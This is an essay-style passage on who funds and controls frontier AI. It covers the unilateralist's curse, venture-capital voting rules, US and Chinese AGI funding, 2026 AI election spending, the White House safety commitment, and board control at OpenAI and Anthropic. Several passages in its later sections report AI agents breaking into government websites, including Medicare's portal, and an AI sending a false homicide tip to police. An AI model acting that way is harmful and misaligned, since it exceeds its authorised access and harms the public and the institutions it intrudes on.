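Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse to superintelligence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If all 72 could afford a frontier model and judged independently, somebody would almost certainly build one with a true value of −1. Most of them can't afford it, but the cost of matching any given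 model falls quickly, so more and more people could build it.

### GPT-2

A small version of this happened in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Connor Leahy built a replica and also decided not to release it. In *Addendum*, he wrote that even an imperfect copy might give somebody a shortcut to a more powerful one.

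Brown University students Gokaslan and Cohen and their colleagues recreated OpenAI's GPT-2 and released their version. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding a model works only if it is difficult to replicate. Their version took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

Two of the three groups held back, but the third released its model, which decided the matter for all of them. The students may have been right, since OpenAI released the full model that November and nobody has shown that either release did serious harm. But training the students' model cost $50,000, so thousands of other people could have made the same choice. Training Grok 4 cost nearly ten thousand times as much, so very few people could make that decision.

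### Investors who want one optimist to decide

Many venture capital firms deliberately let their most enthusiastic partner overrule the rest. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 35 of the largest American firms. For the youngest startups, 60% of the firms let a single partner invest whatever the others thought, and another 30% allowed it unless someone vetoed it. Only 20% let one partner decide at the next stage, and fewer did so for mature startups.

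Malenko and colleagues also modeled a fund whose five partners make 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost is 55.7% if a single partner can champion a deal and get it approved, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if everyone must agree. A startup like the early Google may be brilliant in one respect and badly flawed in others, so most partners see only the flaws. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the study, concludes that the single-champion rule is best only when a few successes are worth vastly more than everything else.

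That reasoning suits investors because they can lose no more than they put in, but the public's losses have no such limit. In the five-backer table, letting one backer decide instead of three raises the chance that a good project is funded by 3.1 percentage points and the chance that a harmful one is funded by 54.7 points. If the two kinds are equally common and equally hard to recognize, the change is worthwhile only if a good project helps the world about 18 times as much as a harmful one hurts it. Some people expect AGI to be that good, but anyone who takes extinction seriously should want more backers to agree before a project is funded than a venture capitalist would.

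Voting rules inside firms also change how many people can start a project. Suppose five firms have five partners each, and any one firm could fund the harmful project. The project starts 98.7% of the time if a single partner can commit a firm, but 14.6% of the time if each firm requires a majority.

Real partners may adjust their votes to the rule, which would make the difference smaller. A partner who can commit the firm's money with a single vote has good reason to be more careful. The firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson moved to a single-vote rule after missing many companies that later succeeded. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses the firm to introduce an argument that changing a voting threshold may not have the intended effect.

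Jaan Tallinn, who backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, gives to charity in a similar way. His advisers recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, through a process designed to favor what at least one of them is excited to fund, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Two grants were recommended even though at least one adviser publicly opposed them. About a tenth of the money followed an average of all the advisers' views. Favoring one adviser's enthusiasm is sensible when funding small research groups, where a bad choice usually just wastes the grant, but riskier when deciding whether to fund a frontier laboratory.

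### Do the assumptions fit AI's backers?

The model assumes that backers make independent errors, but people who talk to each other tend to make the same ones. Several early backers of DeepMind and OpenAI knew each other and had heard the same arguments about superintelligence. If all five backers shared the same error, they would always agree, and the harmful project would start 15.9% of the time whether it needed support from one of them or all five.

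If half of the variance in each backer's error comes from a common source, the chance that at least one of five backers starts the harmful project falls from 57.8% to about 41%, but the chance that at least three agree to start it rises from 3.1% to about 11%. A close-knit group of backers is therefore less likely to include a lone optimist, but its members are also less able to check each other's errors.

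Investors with similar backgrounds can make similar errors even if they never talk to each other. In *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) studied more than 18,500 scores that investors at an American startup program gave to applicants. Investors who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the startup 8–11% higher in the first stage than other investors did. Their scores also predicted success less accurately.

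Backers also care about profit, which Bostrom and colleagues leave out to show that the curse doesn't depend on greed. Suppose private profit makes a project worth one more unit to each backer than to the world. Each backer then approves the harmful project half the time, and at least one of five approves it 97% of the time. Competition can make this worse because, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, a catastrophe that would hit all rivals equally doesn't affect each one's decision about whether to wait. But profit can hold backers back. Microsoft turned OpenAI down in 2017 because it didn't expect enough revenue, not because of any judgment about whether AGI would be good for the world.

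The assumption that fits AI development worst is that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. Musk funded OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders. Each could believe that AGI was dangerous in general and still think that building it themselves would do more good than harm. Such people can go ahead without being unusually optimistic about AI if they are unusually optimistic about themselves. Once one of them starts, the others may decide that joining the race is better than leaving it to somebody worse.

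### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that people do this by talking to each other, discounting their own optimism or deferring to the group.

Talking helps when people disagree because they have seen different evidence. Fitzgerald and Ray found that investors chose better startups when they interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. Rival laboratories find this harder, because evidence that would settle an argument about danger might also help a competitor build the system. People can also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

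Backers can discount their own estimates without talking to each other. A backer's approval changes the outcome only if everyone else has refused, so each backer should ask what the project is probably worth if theirs is the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, assuming that projects' true values follow a bell curve around zero. This threshold is 0.54 with two possible actors and 1 with four. If four backers all use a threshold of 1, the harmful project starts 8.8% of the time instead of 49.9%, and the good one still starts 93.8% of the time.

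Learning that the others have refused should have an even stronger effect. If a project is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1, one approval and four refusals are about 150 times as likely if it is harmful as if it is beneficial. Peter Thiel liked DeepMind partly because other investors didn't. Treating other investors' refusals as a good sign can be a good way to make money, since unpopular companies are cheap, but it is a bad way to judge harm if those investors refused because they saw a danger. In DeepMind's case, most of them had probably never considered whether it could be harmful.

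People are not good at this kind of discounting. In experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, buyers made offers to sellers who knew what an item was worth. A seller accepts only if the item is worth no more than the offer, so acceptance suggests a low value. Buyers should have offered about 3.00 on average but offered 3.78, according to figures in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026). In a version without this trap, they offered 2.03, close to the correct 2.00.

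Deferring to the group is easier, because people can keep their opinions without acting on them. They can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because only one person's error would then count. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The research resumed after they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

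A vote among AI laboratories would have a built-in bias. People who think AGI is a bad idea rarely start companies to build it, so they wouldn't have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest the vote might include everyone the project affects. They also ask whether to exclude a participant who plans to go ahead whatever the result.

### Is acting alone usually bad?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might have gone worse if people had followed their principle. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of the other officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), conceded that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

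They offered two explanations. Past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. Or humanity may have been lucky, in effect making one large bet on science that paid off. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, removing it could do damage wherever that conformity survives. The 2016 paper keeps only the first explanation. Both versions point out that science now rewards originality, so there may be less conformity left to offset.

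The draft also contains an objection that the final paper leaves out. Teaching people to defer to their group helps groups that are already powerful, and the draft's example is a cartel of mafia bosses. The same could happen if a few AI companies agreed on what to build and when. They might avoid a reckless project, but they would also gain power over everyone outside the agreement.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, citing people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who led others out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted hand-washing among doctors. Because dissenters already face punishment and lost funding, the essay recommends arguing about specific harms instead of adding a general rule against acting alone. Its examples are one-sided, because people remember Tubman better than they remember Thomas Austin, who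 released rabbits in Australia that became a major pest. One reader replied that earlier inventors mostly affected how soon an invention arrived, whereas a new technology could now end human history. Another answered that people in every age could have said this.

The essay's argument fits AI in 2010 better than AI in 2026. When DeepMind's founders sought funding, nearly all wealthy people ignored AGI, and a rule of deferring to the majority would have reinforced a mistaken consensus about what was possible. Now that so much venture capital goes to AI, an investor who funds another laboratory is following the crowd, so there is much less excess caution for the curse to correct.

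Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem later. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he imagines a chemist who finds a possible malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because somebody can still stop it during the years of testing that follow. Markets similarly benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless.

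He makes exceptions for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI fell into all three categories. He was particularly concerned about large technology companies, which can release a product to so many people at once that governments may find it too popular to withdraw. He therefore thought these companies should correct for their own optimism before releasing a product.

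## How have governments been persuaded to pay for AI, or to leave it alone?

People who want the American government to pay for AI have usually argued that a foreign rival will otherwise develop it first. The government has repeated this argument but left private backers to pay most of the cost. It has also let the companies regulate themselves, under a voluntary commitment that their leaders signed at the White House in September 2026. AI companies and investors spent about $79 million on that year's congressional elections and gained little from it.

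### The atomic bomb and the Lighthill report

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that another physicist, Leo Szilard, had mostly written. They warned that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee, which started with $6,000 for experiments.

British scientists later gave Roosevelt more useful information. In July 1941 a committee code-named MAUD reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 1,800 tons of TNT. The committee estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, then worth $20 million. Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's own committee, put the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. But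 Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, described the findings to Roosevelt that October. Roosevelt told him to speed up the work and find out what a bomb would cost.

Of the terms in the funding condition, Einstein and Szilard had mostly written about *V*, the value of having the bomb before Germany did. The MAUD committee also supplied *p*, the chance of success, and *C*, the cost. The American plant that used the committee's preferred method cost about $500 million, 25 times the committee's estimate, and the whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Like Sutskever's $10 billion estimate for AGI, the figure was still useful because it gave a backer a price to consider. It was not the only reason the project was funded, since the United States entered the war that December and would have spent more on weapons research anyway.

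A pessimistic report can be just as effective. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic AI research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he argued that programs that solved toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

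British researchers had few other backers, so one skeptic could do a lot of damage. Government funding returned in 1983, after Japan announced a huge computing project, even though researchers had not solved the problem Lighthill described. The government put £200 million into the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing effort with industry.

### Calls for an American AGI project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Training compute was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were having about the same effect, so together they were equivalent to multiplying compute by about ten each year. He reasoned that a few more years at that pace would bring another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

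Aschenbrenner expected the largest computing cluster to have the equivalent of about a million H100 chips by around 2026, and by 2030 to cost more than $1 trillion and use over a fifth of the electricity America produces. He thought China could still win by stealing the laboratories' secrets and building power plants faster. He predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could be trusted with superintelligence.

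Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI spending have held up well. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is already bigger than the million-chip cluster he described, and the $1 trillion a year that he expected companies to invest in AI by 2027 is close to what analysts now expect from the hyperscalers alone. But this weakens the case for a state project, at least as a way to raise money, because if companies will spend that much, a government doesn't have to pay for AGI, though it may still want to control it. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in being believed. He started an investment fund to bet on the boom he had predicted, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

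In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Unlike the MAUD committee, it gave no cost or date, and it offered little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build AGI.

The US government chose cheaper kinds of help. In January 2025 Trump left the funding of Stargate to private backers, but offered to use emergency powers to get its data centers electricity. That year the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which would combine the national laboratories' data and supercomputers into a platform for AI research. The order describes it as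 "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The next month the department announced $320 million for the mission, which is what the hyperscalers spent every four hours in 2026.

| Proposal | Cost | Feasibility | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Over $1 trillion for the largest cluster by 2030 | AGI plausible by 2027 | Could win through theft and faster construction |
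| US–China commission, November 2024 | No estimate | Took it for granted that AGI was achievable | A rival in a race to AGI |
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, from private backers | AGI achievable with enough computers | A competitor for the same investment |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | $320 million announced at first | AI can speed up science; AGI not required | Not named, but the order refers to a race for technological dominance |

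The government has paid far more for chip factories, setting aside $39 billion for grants in a 2022 law. Supporters of that law also pointed to China, but they could tell members of Congress which factories the money would build and where, a level of detail nobody can offer about AGI.

Some people close to the industry thought a state project would be dangerous. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, an early investor in Anthropic, argued with two co-authors that a Manhattan Project for AGI could create the conflict its supporters want to win. They expected China to respond if the United States built superintelligence in a race for dominance, and thought it might sabotage the project or even attack the data centers.

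### What does China pay for?

In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its spending since then seems aimed more at using AI widely and ending dependence on American chips than at racing to AGI.

In May 2024 China created a chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Its national AI fund, created in January 2025, had 60 billion yuan, about a sixth as much. In March 2025 officials announced another fund, which they hoped would attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other fields. That would be about $7 billion a year, an amount the hyperscalers spent in less than four days in 2026.

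Xi Jinping told senior officials in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. The Chinese government's AI Plus plan, published that August, set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which the country could meet without building AGI.

American officials who describe a race to AGI are relying more on what Chinese laboratories say than on what the Chinese state has paid for. China's leaders may still want AGI. Anyone who wanted to build it would also need chips, and a government might keep an AGI project secret. In February 2025, Xi met business leaders including Liang Wenfeng, who says AGI is DeepSeek's goal.

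Fear of a rival can move a government to act even when the fear is mistaken. The German army had largely given up on an atomic bomb by 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began, but American investigators did not establish this until late 1944.

American leaders who cite China's progress in AI as a reason to hurry can also cite the US lead as a reason not to negotiate. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump described AI as a race with no second place. He and Xi had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

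### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. In 2026 they funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

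The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is more than a quarter of all the AI super PACs' spending on the elections. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

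By the general election, public anger about data centers had made AI money awkward for candidates to receive. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million for the general election into safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

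White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that in the races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losers. She points out that the crypto groups had inflated their success rate by funding candidates who were always going to win. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

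These results don't rule out that the money had an effect. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost with any amount of help. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centers contributed to that victory. A donation may also influence a politician who didn't need it to win. And political spending is cheap for this industry. If lighter rules would save the donors $1 billion, spending $79 million is worthwhile if it has an 8% chance of getting those rules.

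### The White House commitment

On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which gave the companies a form of oversight that required no legislation. He signed it with Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House lunch, but Microsoft did not sign.

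The companies agreed to do four things:

- put internal controls in place to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give a team the job of preventing models from hacking into other systems;
- hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work;
- have a committee of the company's board review the auditors' reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The signatories left open turning the steps into law later, and Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

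Trump seems to have accepted the argument that AI is too complicated for outsiders to supervise. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The same day, he promised never to stifle AI's growth. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said technological progress had made the chamber's earlier ideas for AI legislation obsolete.

On December 3 the White House published deadlines for the AI companies' pledges. By December 31 each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold its first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing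 their work.

The administration has been firmer about accidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House task force on AI responded that reporting such incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The task force had not made clear what would happen to a company that refused.

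### Do safety rules protect the public or the largest companies?

Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense software company Palantir, thinks this is happening in AI. He called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly that controls government policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His criticism is more credible because he is an investor in Anthropic and would presumably profit if rules protected it from competitors, although he also backs many other technology companies that might prefer fewer rules.

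The economic argument is that safety rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A hypothetical $20 million audit would have been 0.2% of Anthropic's spending in 2025 but more than 6% of what the Chinese laboratory MiniMax spent in the first nine months of that year. The audit could drive out a small competitor while barely affecting the leader.

Lawmakers can avoid shutting out small companies by exempting them from AI rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 well below the first threshold. A rule like this puts the cost on the companies Lonsdale accuses of wanting regulation, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out small rivals.

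Weak rules can also be a form of capture. The White House commitment applies only to its six signatories, so it puts no burden on newcomers. But each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives these reports or can punish a company for what they reveal. He also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide how companies report incidents.

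That summer, OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the country's financial regulator, and outside researchers discovered this before the company did. Another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of that intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. An auditor who reported only to OpenAI's board would not have helped Australia find out sooner.

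Supporters of the commitment think strict rules could stop useful work, including work on safety. The engineer Shri Narayanan told Rugaber and colleagues that the commitment balances regulation with room to innovate. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, also viewed it favorably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard center on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm.

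The dispute could soon become harder to settle, because the government may become a shareholder in OpenAI. Altman has suggested giving it 5% of the company through a public investment fund, a stake worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. The public would share in the profits, but it would also lose money whenever officials restricted OpenAI. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress.

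### The 2013 debate about elites

In 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered whether the world could rely on its political and business leaders to handle human-level AI without special preparation. The hopeful argument was that AI would probably arrive after visible warnings, that leaders who saw them would take safety measures, and that those measures would be enough.

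Optimists argued that performance in fields such as vision and speech had mostly improved smoothly, and that new ideas usually take years to refine. Governments had acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and were spending heavily on climate change. Leaders also had a more selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster, since it could kill them too. They could use simple signs of expertise, such as Nobel Prizes, to find good advice. Early AI systems might also help make later ones safe.

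Pessimists replied that leaders had plenty of information before the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis and still made terrible decisions. Intelligent people often said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had expected AI soon had not worried much about it. One skeptic put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. The hopeful argument is also fragile because all three of its steps must hold. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51%.

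So far the optimists have been right about the warnings. Training compute has grown steadily, and the break-ins of 2026 were hard to miss. They were only partly right that leaders would respond. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and Washington and Beijing agreed to the incident channel. On November 10, 2026, a group of governments declared that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms the same day. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the pledge lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

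Other decisions fit the pessimists' view better. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to work independently, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The idea that leaders could follow Nobel Prize winners has not worked well either, because the winners' warnings don't settle whether to stop building AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won in 2024, have warned about AI, but Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, while Hassabis still runs its AI laboratory.

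Both sides were thinking about leaders, but voters have been quicker to set limits. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

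## Can backers steer or stop what they have paid for?

Most backers have little say over what a frontier laboratory does with their money. Founders hold the deciding votes at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors. Backers have had the most influence when they attached conditions to money a company couldn't easily replace, and they mostly used those conditions to protect their returns. There is hardly any public evidence that investors worried about safety have changed a major decision.

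### Board seats and extra votes

A company's directors hire and fire its chief executive and approve its largest decisions. A backer with a seat on the board learns the company's plans and gets one vote on them, but still has to persuade the other directors. Directors also owe a legal duty to the company, so they can't simply follow the instructions of whoever nominated them.

Founders can keep control of the board by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose a fraction *s* of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one. The ten-vote shares then have

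10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

of the votes, which is a majority once *s* passes 1/11, or 9.1%. If Mark Zuckerberg held all of Meta's ten-vote shares and no others, his 61% of the votes would require only about 13.5% of the company. A shareholder proposal that he opposes fails even if everybody else votes for it.

Investors tested Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta in October 2022, when the company was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality and its share price had fallen by more than half. Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking him to cut staff costs by at least a fifth and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later he announced 11,000 layoffs. But the virtual reality division lost about $16 billion in 2023, more than the year before. Shareholders could hurt Zuckerberg by selling, and that may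 have pushed him to save money elsewhere, but they couldn't make him give up a project he believed in.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner.

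OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, and shareholders could not remove the nonprofit's directors because they had not elected them. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion and could veto a merger, but it had no seat on the board and no say in who ran the company. It learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

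Microsoft and the staff had other kinds of power. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a license to use its models. Satya Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The dismissal also put in doubt a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in which employees were about to sell some of their shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Even Sutskever signed their letter. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their board seats.

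Microsoft and the staff would each have found this harder to do alone. Microsoft could run the existing models but needed researchers to build new ones, and the researchers needed computers. Together they could have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft and left the nonprofit with little to control. Some of those who signed might not have gone through with it, since signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, but the directors could have found out only by risking the whole company.

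The crisis's lessons about safety are less clear. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly out of concern about safety. But WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had wanted to stop a specific dangerous model and could explain why.

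In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that people whose job is to protect a company's mission can harm both its investors and the mission. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the brand's Israeli partner. In response, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and later got rid of its entire ice cream business.

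Jesse Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had similarly achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and all the directors who cared about safety left. This may overstate their defeat, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. It is also hard to draw a general rule, because only three companies have ever had such an arrangement (the third is Anthropic).

### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

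Investors could not dismiss OpenAI's nonprofit directors, but they could make the company's next funding depend on changing its structure. SoftBank promised OpenAI a large investment in March 2025, and $22.5 billion of it reportedly depended on the company completing a restructuring (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025). OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to the restructuring, which gave Microsoft a strong position in the negotiations.

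OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, resisted. Under a compromise completed in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control and the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* lists the resulting ownership stakes.

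| Holder | Stake | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit | 26%, worth about $130 billion | Appoints and removes the company's directors; its safety committee can stop a release |
| Microsoft | 27%, worth about $135 billion | Can use OpenAI's models through 2032 |
| Other investors and employees | 47% | A share of the profits, without the old cap |

According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the OpenAI Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion worth from it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. An independent panel of experts has to verify any AGI claim OpenAI makes, so the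 company can't end those rights early just by announcing AGI.

Later funding reduced the early holders' percentages. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimates that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would together own about 46% of OpenAI if they paid everything they had promised by March 2026. Even with a majority of the shares, they could not choose the directors, because the Foundation does.

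The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The directors tried something similar in 2023, but the result supports his view. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not also sit on the company's board. The rest can serve on both, so most of the nonprofit's directors may be overseeing a company board they sit on.

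SoftBank's condition, which protected its investment, gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure. A demand from the attorneys general, who had not funded the company, kept it from cutting the nonprofit out.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders could plan their company's structure in advance. At the end of its third major funding round, the company created a special class of shares for an independent trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust's right to choose directors would grow over time and as the company raised more money. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement describes five classes of shares.

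| Class | Held by | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
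| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of Anthropic but still 50.1% of the general votes. Ten-vote shares like Meta's could not give such a small stake a majority.

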